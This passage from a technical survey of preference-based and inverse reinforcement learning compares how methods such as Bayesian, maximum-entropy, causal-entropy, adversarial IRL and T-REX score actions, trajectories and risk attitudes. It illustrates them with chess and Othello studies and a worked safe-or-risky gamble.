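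### Scoring actions

When people compare two actions in the same state, the natural score is the action value. The logistic rule depends only on the difference between the scores, and the state value cancels out of it:

$$Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2) = A(s,a_1) - A(s,a_2).$$

So these comparisons can't show whether a person scores actions by value or by advantage, or how good the state itself is. The agent doesn't need to know the state's value, since it only has to take the action with the highest score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* about optimal advantages, which they learn from sums over whole segments. An agent can act on the learned advantages directly, with no further search for a policy.

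When people compare states or actions, they forecast the outcomes themselves. The algorithm therefore doesn't have to assign credit, but people have to be able to forecast. The survey rates state comparisons as only slightly less demanding than action comparisons. Knox and colleagues' preference model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, though they expect this assumption to hold less well where people have less expertise.

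A person may also misunderstand the question and judge immediate quality instead, which reverses her answer in the case of a worn engine. It is also unclear how to combine judgements of immediate quality over time. If she finds one state more pleasant than another, we still don't know whether one visit to the first is worth ten visits to the second. Wirth and colleagues cite two earlier studies of people advising learning agents, both of which found feedback about immediate rewards difficult to use.

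### Annotated chess games

Chess annotators are unusually well placed to forecast outcomes because they are typically strong players with no time limit who can consult colleagues, books and computers. They mark positions on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, and grade moves from "??" (very poor) to "!!" (very good). The position marks correspond roughly to state values, and the move grades to action advantages. For example, the only move that avoids immediate defeat may deserve "!!" even though it leaves a poor position, and a move that misses a checkmate is bad even if the player still has a good position.

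In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012), Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted 190,143 usable move comparisons from a database of 86,767 annotated games. They converted each one into a comparison of positions by playing the moves and then searching ahead to a quiet position, to avoid judging the board halfway through an exchange of pieces. They described positions using 16 features from Cuckoo, an open-source chess engine, including material, piece placement and king safety. They fitted the feature weights using a ranking support vector machine with the usual margin of 1, then put the weights back into the engine.

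The learned weights ordered 65.1% of held-out pairs correctly, close to the 66.2% for Cuckoo's original weights, but the learned engines played much worse than the original. The original engine had an Elo rating of 2966, and an engine with random weights had 2332. The learned engines' ratings fell well between the two and rose with more data. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about five games in eight. As with trajectory utilities, accuracy on the comparisons was a poor predictor of the resulting policy's quality.

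*Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2014) added the position symbols. It compared positions only within the same game, partly because annotators may use the symbols differently, and obtained 5.05 million comparisons. Engines trained on these played much better than engines trained on move comparisons, and adding the move comparisons brought no further gain. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since a tenth of the games supplied 500,000 position comparisons, while all the games together supplied only 190,000 move comparisons.

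Annotators often suggest how play should continue. The engines did best when Wirth and Fürnkranz attached a symbol to the position at the end of the suggested moves rather than to the position on the board. This fits a value-based utility, because the annotator's evaluation assumes a policy that includes the suggested moves.

The learned engines still played worse than the original, and they undervalued the pieces. Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that annotators mark only interesting positions, and that being a queen down is too obviously bad to need a comment. To test this, they took positions that annotators had marked as decisively lost, removed another piece from the losing side, and labeled the result as worse still. Engines trained with these artificial examples beat all the other learned engines, though not the original. Adding positions in which a player had resigned didn't help further.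 *On Learning From Game Annotations* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2015), the full journal article, gives the same explanation for the shortfall. So even when annotators predict outcomes well, a learner can fail to learn basic values if they judge only the states that interest them.

### Learning from the moves of Othello players

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. The player with more discs at the end wins. Runarsson and Lucas had no annotations, so they inferred preferences from games in French competitions. They assumed that the position after the player's actual move was better than the position after any other legal move.

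*Imitating play from game trajectories* (Runarsson and Lucas, 2012) compares preference learning with temporal-difference learning, which estimates the expected final result from each position. Trained on the same games with the same simple features, the preference learner matched the experts' moves better and played better.

Runarsson and Lucas (2014), in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, extended the comparison, using 1,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing. One set of features had 192 weights, one for each possible state (empty, black or white) of each of the 64 squares. The other had 6,561 weights for patterns of four to six squares. The loss again penalised margins below 1, but this time it squared the shortfall. The best version swapped the colours whenever White was to move, so that the board was always represented from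 Black's side.

With the pattern features, this version chose the expert's move 53% of the time on average. It also won its match against every opponent in a league of 17 programs that looked one move ahead, beating its strongest rival by 1,134.5 points to 865.5.

The simpler features show how the two methods differ. A disc in a corner is valuable because nobody can flip it, and a disc next to an empty corner is dangerous because it can give the opponent the corner. The preference learner reliably learned both facts, but the temporal-difference learner did not learn the second. This is probably because whoever takes the corner has often flipped the neighbouring discs by the end of the game, so playing next to the corner no longer looks like a mistake.

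Whether the Othello scores are values is debatable. Runarsson and Lucas distinguish them from a value function because they only have to rank the moves, not estimate the probability of winning. The survey still lists the work under value-based utilities, which is reasonable if strong players choose moves for their long-term consequences. But the learner would also copy the players' bad habits. One program trained with temporal-difference learning made very different moves from the experts and was still among the strongest in the league.

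### Comparing actions under a supplied policy

The survey's definition assumes optimal play after the state or action in question. A value under some other policy can put the same options in a different order. Suppose a chess player can sacrifice a piece or make a quiet move, with these chances of winning:

| Move | If she plays perfectly afterwards | If she plays like a beginner afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
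| Sacrifice | 100% | 20% |
| Quiet move | 60% | 50% |

The sacrifice has a higher value than the quiet move under the optimal policy, but a lower value under the beginner's. An expert could correctly recommend either move, depending on which policy she has in mind, and we can't tell from her answer alone which policy that was.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, remove this ambiguity by supplying the policy:

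1. The algorithm starts with a random policy $\pi$ and samples a set of states.
2. In each state it tries every action many times in a simulator and follows $\pi$ after the first step.
3. If one action leads to significantly better trajectories than another, it records a preference for that action.
4. It trains a model to rank the actions in any state, adopts the top-ranked action as its new policy, and repeats the process.

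Each round compares actions by their value under the current policy, $Q^\pi$. A person making the comparisons can look at sample runs instead of imagining optimal play. However, the method needs many runs and a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley, with numerical rewards in place of a human judge. An older method could learn from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others, while the preference method needed only a clear difference between any two actions. With nine actions available, the older method could use 27% of the sampled states in the pole task and 15% in the car task, compared with 78% and 54% for the preference method. As the number of actions grew, the preference method's success rate stayed roughly constant, while the older method's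 fell.

The comparisons don't require numerical rewards. For a simulated cancer treatment, Fürnkranz and colleagues preferred one course of treatment to another if the patient survived only under the first. If the patient survived under both, the preferred course had to be at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. In an earlier study, the patient's death had to be given a numerical reward, and the value used was -60, which Fürnkranz and colleagues considered arbitrary.

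Without numerical returns, the algorithm counts how often each action wins the comparison, which can favour a different action than expected return does. If the risky action in the safe-or-risky task succeeds 48% of the time, its expected return is $0.48 \times 11 - 0.52 \times 10 = 0.08$, slightly better than playing safe. But it loses 52% of the comparisons with the safe action, so counting wins favours playing safe.

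### When the odds change

Suppose the chance of winning the gamble falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the payoffs stay the same. The value of the risky action is now

$$Q(\text{risky}) = 0.4 \times 11 + 0.6 \times (-10) = -1.6.$$

| | Chance of winning 0.5 | Chance of winning 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return of the lucky gamble | 11 | 11 |
| Return of the safe choice | 0 | 0 |
| Return of the unlucky gamble | -10 | -10 |
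| Value of the risky action | 0.5 | -1.6 |
| Value of the safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal advantage of the risky action | 0 | -1.6 |
| Optimal advantage of the safe action | -0.5 | 0 |

An agent that learned action values under the old odds still values the risky action at 0.5, so it keeps gambling and loses 1.6 on average each time. An agent that learned the three returns can combine them with the new odds and switch to the safe action. It must know the new odds or learn them by trial, but the person doesn't have to answer any new questions. Even a small change in the odds can matter, because the best action switches once the chance of winning drops below $10/21$, or about 47.6%.

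Telling the first agent about the new odds would not help. A value of 0.5 could come from this gamble or from a guaranteed payment of 0.5, and only the gamble is worth less when the odds worsen. The agent would need the separate payoffs to tell these cases apart, but it has only their average.

Wirth and colleagues conclude that value-based utilities are difficult to transfer to other domains. In a version of chess where the queen could move only one square at a time, a checkmate would be worth as much as before, but the weight a learner had given to queens would be far too high. Return scores also have limits, since they are reliable only for the kinds of outcome people have compared. If the new gamble could also lose 50, the agent could not work out how bad that is from the three learned returns.

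## Which definition inverse reinforcement learning methods use

Nearly every inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method produces a reward for each step, and the sum of these rewards is a return-based utility. The methods differ in how they test a candidate reward function against the expert's behaviour. Some score each action by its value, some score each trajectory by its return, and some compare averages over the trajectories a policy produces. The choice matters most when outcomes depend on chance.

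### Constraints and probabilities on action values

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the expert acts optimally. A reward function is then a candidate only if no action has a higher value than the one the expert takes:

$$Q^{\pi_E}(s, \pi_E(s)) \ge Q^{\pi_E}(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This is a value-based score, and the later policy it assumes is the expert's own. If the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows. The expert's action then only has to lead, on average, to next states of at least as high a value as any other action does.

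For an expert who always gambles in the safe-or-risky task, there is a single constraint:

$$0.5\, r_{\text{win}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{lose}} \ge r_{\text{safe}}.$$

The true rewards of 11, -10 and 0 satisfy it, as do three zeros. A reward of -10 for winning and 11 for losing also satisfies it, because only the average reward of the two outcomes matters.

The first two of the paper's three algorithms assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy. State values under a fixed policy are linear in the rewards, so the learner can search for rewards by linear programming without having to compute an optimal policy.

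A strict constraint copes badly with mistakes, since one careless action can rule out the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the expert's actions as evidence. In the simplest form of their model, the probability of an action depends on its optimal value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)}}.$$

Bayesian methods combine the formula's action probabilities with prior beliefs about the rewards to get a probability for every reward function. Optimal advantages would give the same probabilities, as with comparisons of two actions. In the safe-or-risky task, the formula gives the risky action a probability of 0.62. If the prize falls from 11 to 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average and the probability drops to 0.38.

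The drawback is the amount of computation, because the optimal values have to be computed again for each candidate reward function. Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

### Matching what a policy produces on average

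Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim to perform as well as the expert, whether or not they find the true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of those features:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

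The policy's expected return is then $\theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Any policy with the same feature expectations as the expert therefore earns the same expected return, whatever the weights $\theta$ are.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by as wide a margin as possible. It then computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies and repeats. They prove that the algorithm stops after a small number of rounds with performance close to the expert's, though it may never recover the expert's reward function.

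The score here is the expected return of a whole policy, so it is a return-based utility. It also treats chance correctly, because it averages over the real transition probabilities. An expert who gambles in 62% of episodes averages 0.31 wins, 0.31 losses and 0.38 safe choices per episode, and a learner can match these averages only by gambling equally often.

However, an optimal policy gambles either always or never, unless the two actions are equally good. To match an imperfect expert, the learner has to mix several policies, and in longer tasks many mixtures match the expert equally well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among these mixtures.

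### Weighting trajectories by their return

Their own rule is to choose the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, among all those that match the expert's feature totals. When actions have certain results, this gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \theta \cdot \phi(s_t, a_t),$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{R_\theta}$ over all possible trajectories. This is the logistic rule extended from two options to every trajectory the agent could follow. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and one whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable.

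Ziebart and colleagues use three equally good routes from A to B to show how the return-weighted model differs from action-level models. The first two routes share their opening stretch, and the third branches off at the start. The return-weighted model gives each route a probability of one third. A softmax of optimal action values gives the two opening moves equal probability, so the third route gets 50% and the first two get 25% each. Routes through places with many alternatives therefore lose probability even when they are equally good, a problem known as label bias.

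Both kinds of model were tested on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. Each model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given the start and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
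| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Optimal action values, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Optimal action values, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Return-weighted trajectories | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The return-weighted model's advantage was statistically significant but small. Replacing travel time with learned preferences helped much more than changing the likelihood did. The test also treats driving as deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left.

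### How luck comes to look like a choice

For tasks with chance, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{R_\theta(\tau)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This gives badly wrong probabilities in the safe-or-risky task. The lucky gamble has a weight of $0.5 \times e^{11} \approx 29{,}937$, the unlucky gamble $0.5 \times e^{-10} \approx 0.00002$ and the safe choice $e^0 = 1$. The risky action therefore has a probability of $29{,}937 / 29{,}938 \approx 0.99997$. With a prize of 9, the probability is still 0.9998, although the gamble now loses on average.

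Almost all of this probability belongs to the lucky trajectory, which no policy can produce more than half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(R_\theta(\tau) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right).$$

In this form, the model treats the agent as if it could choose the outcomes of chance events. Each outcome carries a penalty, its negative log probability, which is subtracted from the return. For a coin landing the right way, the penalty is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which is small compared with a prize of 11. If the chance of winning were one in a thousand, the penalty would rise to only 6.9, and the model would still give the risky action a probability of 98%.

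The derivation shows where this comes from. Ziebart and colleagues first imagine that chance has settled in advance where every action would lead. Once that is settled the task is deterministic, so they can apply the exponential rule and then average over the ways chance might have turned out. In the safe-or-risky task there are two:

- If the gamble would win, the agent takes it with a probability of 0.99998.
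- If it would lose, the agent takes it with a probability of 0.00005.

The average is 50%, and the agent almost never loses. It behaves like someone who sees the coin before deciding.

Computing this average takes too much computation in large tasks, so they also assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour, and on that basis treat the normalising sum $Z$ as the same however chance turns out. Here, $Z$ is about 59,875 when the gamble would win and about 1 when it would lose. Treating these as equal moves nearly all the probability to the winning case, which is how 50% becomes 99.997%. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the argument for tasks with chance as heuristic, in contrast to the rigorous derivation for deterministic tasks.

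| Model | Probability of gambling, prize 11 | Probability of gambling, prize 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return-weighted, chance settled in advance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Return-weighted, with the approximation | 0.99997 | 0.9998 |
| Action values | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The error also affects what the learner infers. Suppose the expert gambles 62% of the time for a prize of 11, so a long record contains 31% wins, 31% losses and 38% safe choices. If the return-weighted model is free to set all three returns, it fits this record perfectly by giving wins and losses the same return, 0.5 higher than that of playing safe. Wins and losses are equally common because the coin is fair, but the model can match their frequencies only this way. With the true rewards, the model fits the record very badly because it predicts almost no losses.

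The learner has in effect recovered the action values and stored them as returns, which would mislead an agent once the odds changed. A researcher who saw only the inflated gambling probabilities might also mistake the model's error for risk-seeking by the expert.

### Soft action values

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, criticise the earlier treatment of chance for letting future states influence earlier actions, although an agent only learns the next state after it has acted. They still match the expert's feature totals, but maximise causal entropy, which adds up how unpredictable each action is, given only what the agent knows when it acts. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, develops the same principle at thesis length for decision-making, games and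 control.

The solution has the same structure as ordinary action values:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\text{soft}}(s')\right],$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s)}.$$

The only change is that the state value uses a "soft" maximum instead of the ordinary one. If a state has one action worth 5, its soft value is 5. If it has two such actions, its soft value is $5 + \log 2 \approx 5.69$, so having more good actions raises a state's value. This removes the label bias in the three-route example. The shared opening stretch leads to two good routes, so the agent takes it with probability two thirds.

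The safe-or-risky task has only one decision, so the soft action values equal the ordinary ones. With a prize of 11, these are 0.5 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. The probability of choosing the risky action is 0.62 when the prize is 11 and 0.38 when it is 9, as in Bayesian IRL. The true rewards now fit the expert's record, but so do any other rewards that make the risky action better than the safe one by 0.5 on average.

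The two methods come apart when there are later decisions. Bayesian IRL assumes that the expert will act optimally from the next step on, even though it allows for a mistake now. Soft action values assume that the expert will stay as unpredictable as before, and they include a bonus for that unpredictability. In the engine-replacement problem this is enough to reverse the more likely action:

| | Optimal action values | Soft action values |
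| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a good engine | 5.34 | 9.43 |
| Value of a worn engine | 4.31 | 8.70 |
| Probability of replacing a worn engine | 56% | 49% |

An owner who follows the soft policy replaces a good engine 24% of the time, which wastes money. A good engine is therefore worth less to him relative to a worn one, so paying for a replacement is less attractive. The gap depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying them all by 100 would make the soft policy almost deterministic, and it would nearly always replace the worn engine.

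To fit the rewards, the algorithm computes the soft policy for the current weights and the feature totals that policy produces under the real transition probabilities. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between the expert's total for that feature and the policy's. Gleave and Toyer show that, for rewards linear in the features, this is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the expert's actions. Maximizing that probability also makes sense when the reward is a neural network. The feature-matching argument no longer applies in that case, but they report that the method still works well in practice.

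Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested their causal method on a simulated helicopter hovering in place. They generated five demonstration flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to an optimal controller. They compared their method with maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for rewards under which the demonstrations clearly beat every alternative. No reward function met this condition for such imperfect flights, and the resulting controller performed poorly. The causal method's controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function, and often better. The experiment did not include the return-weighted model, so the argument against that model is purely mathematical.

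### Why the two models agree without chance

With $\gamma = 1$, we can write the log-probability that the soft policy takes all the actions in a trajectory as

$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = R(\tau) - V^{\text{soft}}(s_0) - L(\tau),$$

where

$$L(\tau) = \sum_t \left[r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + V^{\text{soft}}(s_{t+1}) - Q^{\text{soft}}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Each term of $L$ measures how much better a step turned out than the agent could expect when it chose the action, so $L$ is the trajectory's luck. The lucky gamble has a return of 11 and luck of 10.5, while the unlucky one has a return of -10 and luck of -10.5. Subtracting luck from return leaves 0.5 for both.

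When each action has only one possible result, $L$ is zero, leaving the return minus a constant that depends only on the start state. This is the return-weighted model, so scoring trajectories by return and scoring actions by soft value are equivalent in a deterministic task. The taxi result supports both equally and is evidence only against optimal action values.

### Separating rewards from advantages

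Computing soft values exactly is impractical in large tasks with unknown transition probabilities. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) instead train two models against each other. One is a policy that tries to imitate the expert. The other is a classifier that tries to tell the expert's steps from the policy's:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

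If training succeeds, the classifier can no longer distinguish the expert's actions from the learned policy's, and $D$ is one half everywhere. Then $e^f$ equals the probability that the expert takes the action, so $f$ is the soft advantage, $Q^{\text{soft}} - V^{\text{soft}}$. This score is value-based, so it would not carry over to a new environment.

Fu and colleagues therefore split the function into two parts:

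$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The method is meant to make $g$ the reward and $h$ the soft state value. If this works, a designer can discard $h$ and train a new agent on $g$ alone. *ARM-IRL* (2025), which applies the method to measuring resilience, gives the usual definition of success. A learned reward is "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under any transition probabilities.

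Gleave and Toyer prove that the split recovers the true reward up to a constant if training succeeds and three conditions hold: the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and the states are "linked". Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and every pair of states must be connected by a chain of such links. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, where the agent has to move one cell at a time and every move changes colour, no chain connects black cells to white ones. Adding an action for staying put connects them. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robotics and Atari benchmarks satisfy the linking condition.

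The safe-or-risky task shows why the transitions have to be deterministic. Suppose the gamble leads to one of two states, Won or Lost, where the agent collects its reward. Once the policy gambles as often as the expert, it also wins as often. Then $f$ must equal $\log 0.62$ for both outcomes, because the expert took the same action in each. So $h$ must be the same for Won and Lost, and therefore $g$ must be too. Even perfect training gives winning and losing the same reward, which is the mistake the return-weighted model makes.

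In experiments, Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned this way transferred well to altered environments, while rewards from unmodified IRL methods often did not. This is good evidence for the method in tasks where chance plays little part, but not in gambles like the one above.

### Ranking whole demonstrations

T-REX, which Brown and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asks for more than demonstrations. Someone also has to rank them from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and training pushes the summed rewards into the same order as the ranking through the logistic rule:

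$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_i} r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} r(s)}}.$$

This is the kind of additive return-based utility that preference learning uses. It contains the same exponential of the return as the 2008 model, but luck doesn't make the learned returns wrong if the person ranks trajectories by outcome. She is comparing two trajectories that have already happened, so she can choose the lucky gamble over the unlucky one, whereas a demonstrator can only choose whether to gamble. If she ranks them by the quality of the decisions instead, the learned returns are wrong again.

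In practice, T-REX trains on segments of the ranked trajectories. *TROFI* (2025), which uses T-REX to learn from a fixed dataset, describes the procedure. The algorithm picks two ranked trajectories, cuts a fixed-length segment from a random starting point in each, and ranks the segments in the same order as their trajectories. Some of these labels must be wrong, since a poor trajectory can contain a good segment.

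In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues argued that IRL cannot improve on the expert's demonstrations. Ranking the demonstrations can make this possible. If they get steadily faster from worst to best, a reward for speed fits the ranking and also favours runs faster than the best one. Brown and colleagues tested their ranking-based method, T-REX, on three simulated walking and running robots with mediocre demonstrations. On two of them, T-REX did significantly better than the demonstrations, whichever level of demonstrator skill they tried.

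### How much work the policy causes

Every method has to relate rewards to behaviour, usually through a policy. The methods differ in where they get that policy and how often they have to compute it.

| Method | What it scores | Where the policy comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ng and Russell's constraints | Action values | The expert's policy, which the learner knows |
| Feature matching | Expected return of a policy | A new optimal policy in every round |
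| Bayesian IRL | Optimal action values | An optimal policy for every candidate reward |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Returns of trajectories | Action probabilities, recomputed after every change of weights |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | Soft action values | A soft policy, recomputed after every change of weights |
| Adversarial IRL | Soft advantages, split into reward and value | A policy that trains alongside the reward |
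| T-REX | Summed rewards of ranked trajectories | None until the reward is finished |

Solving the task again for each candidate reward is exact but slow. Adversarial IRL avoids this by improving one policy a little at a time and training the classifier on samples from it. Guided cost learning, an earlier method that Gleave and Toyer also describe, takes a similar approach for the return-weighted model. It samples trajectories from its current policy and weights each one by $e^{R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$, where $q(\tau)$ is the probability of sampling it. The weights correct for the policy being out of date, so a few training steps are enough after each change in the reward. However, the main guarantees of both methods depend on the deterministic case.

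T-REX has the fewest requirements at this stage, because it can fit the reward without a simulator or the transition probabilities. It requires a policy only at the end, when an agent learns to maximise the fitted reward.

No single likelihood has replaced the others. Gleave and Toyer called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation in 2022. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list feature matching, entropy, likelihood-based and adversarial methods side by side. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the causal framework but still uses the older formula for chance, which writes a trajectory's probability as its transition probabilities times the exponential of its discounted rewards. Because the name "maximum entropy"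 is used for both the older and the causal treatment of chance, readers need to check a method's likelihood to know which one it uses.

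## Attitudes to risk: utilities that are not linear in the return

Most of the methods so far assume that a person wants the highest expected return. Such a person takes the gamble in the safe-or-risky task, because it is worth 0.5 on average. Many people would turn it down, because losing 10 would bother them more than winning 11 would please them. A curved utility function $u(G)$ of the return can represent this. The person avoids risk if the curve flattens as the return grows, and seeks risk if it steepens.

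The utility function can also have a jump. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining company that has promised its customers a fixed amount. Every unit it mines earns the same money, but falling short of the promise brings a penalty and damages the company's reputation. This utility is non-additive, like the curved ones.

### Averaging before or after applying the utility

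A gamble has several possible returns, so a designer can apply $u$ before or after taking the average. The two options have names in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where each step gives several kinds of reward and "scalarising" means combining them into one number:

- expected scalarised return (ESR) is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(G)]$, the average utility of the trajectories;
- scalarised expected return (SER) is $u(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G])$, the utility of the average return.

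The two agree if $u$ is a straight line. With $u(G) = \sqrt{G + 10}$, they rank the options in the safe-or-risky task differently:

| | Expected return | ESR | SER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky action | 0.5 | $0.5\sqrt{21} + 0.5\sqrt{0} \approx 2.29$ | $\sqrt{10.5} \approx 3.24$ |
| Safe action | 0 | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ | $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ |

ESR ranks the safe option above the gamble, while SER does the reverse. With one kind of reward, SER ranks policies by expected return for any increasing $u$, so curving $u$ can't make it risk-averse.

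SER does change the ranking if $u$ can fall, or if there are several kinds of reward. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, use the utility $\log x_1 + \log x_2$ for two kinds of reward, which favours a balance between them. The totals below reproduce the utilities in their example:

| Policy | Totals | ESR | SER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the lopsided action | (9, 1) | $\log 9$ | $\log 9$ |
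| Always the balanced action | (4, 4) | $\log 16$ | $\log 16$ |
| Coin flip between two lopsided actions | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | $\log 9$ | $\log 25$ |

Under SER the coin flip is best because its average is (5, 5), although each of its outcomes is worse than (4, 4). This violates the consistency condition of Colaço Carr and colleagues, under which a mixture of two equally good prospects can't be better than either.

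The appropriate criterion depends on how often the policy will run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs every day. The company cares about average power use and delay, so SER fits. ESR is appropriate for a patient who goes through a treatment once and cares about how it turns out. Of the two, only ESR gives each trajectory a score, so it is the natural choice for modelling a person who compares trajectories.

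A designer can also apply $u$ to each step's reward and add up the results, which gives an ordinary additive utility. Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three treatments. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic substances. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day, and also around 400 in a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker would receive about 17.5 a day, and the other two would receive 28 and 56. The daily limit is therefore a reason to give him that task every day, but his total dose would reach 525 after 30 days. Mertens and colleagues know of no existing method that optimises for several timescales at once.

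### Why past reward can change the best action

The usual recursive calculation of action values, called the Bellman recursion, can ignore the reward $c$ that the agent has already collected, because $c$ raises the expected return of every option equally. Under ESR, the agent has to compare the options by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(c + \text{future return})\right],$$

and $c$ no longer drops out.

Suppose that the agent can reach the safe-or-risky task with either 0 or 100 already collected:

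| Already collected | ESR of the risky action | ESR of the safe action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| 100 | $0.5\sqrt{121} + 0.5\sqrt{100} = 10.50$ | $\sqrt{110} \approx 10.49$ |

The agent should play safe when its return so far is 0 and gamble when it is 100, switching at about 45. The state is the same in both cases, so no policy that depends only on the state can be right in both.

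Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, expect most people's attitude to risk to depend on how much they already have. For example, someone with nothing may take a guaranteed €50 over a chance of €150, while someone who already has €1,000 may prefer the chance. They also construct a four-step task in which the best policy that ignores past reward falls 0.5 short of the optimum, on a utility scale from 0 to 4. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that most research may have kept to linear utilities because the Bellman recursion breaks down for nonlinear ones.

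SER has a different problem. In the example with two kinds of reward, the value of one lopsided action depends on how often the agent takes the other one. The learner can't evaluate an action without knowing the whole policy's average rewards, so it has to optimise all the action probabilities together.

### Adding the running total to the state

Under ESR, the Bellman recursion works again if the state includes the reward collected so far. Lazzati and Metelli use a version of this method that Bäuerle and Rieder published in 2014. The state becomes a pair $(s, y)$, where $y$ is the running total. The agent receives no reward until the last step, when it receives $u(y)$ for the final total. The best action again depends only on the current enlarged state and the time.

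A single reward at the end gives a learner little to go on, so Kim and colleagues spread the utility over the steps. The first step earns $u(r)$, and every later step earns the change in utility that it causes:

$$\tilde r = u(y + r) - u(y).$$

These rewards sum to $u(G)$ because the intermediate terms cancel. With 100 already collected, winning the gamble gives a reward of 0.51 and losing it gives −0.49. With nothing collected, the rewards are 1.42 and −3.16. Changing the state has made this utility additive, as a similar change did for the coffee-cup utility.

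A running total adds much less to the state than a full history, but it can still make the state space very large. If every sequence of actions leads to a different total, the number of possible totals grows exponentially with the number of steps. The usual remedy is to round the rewards. In a 20-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, rounding each reward to the nearest 0.05 leaves at most 401 possible totals, each off by at most 0.5. The state space is still up to 401 times as large as it would be without the total, and each further kind of reward needs its own running total.

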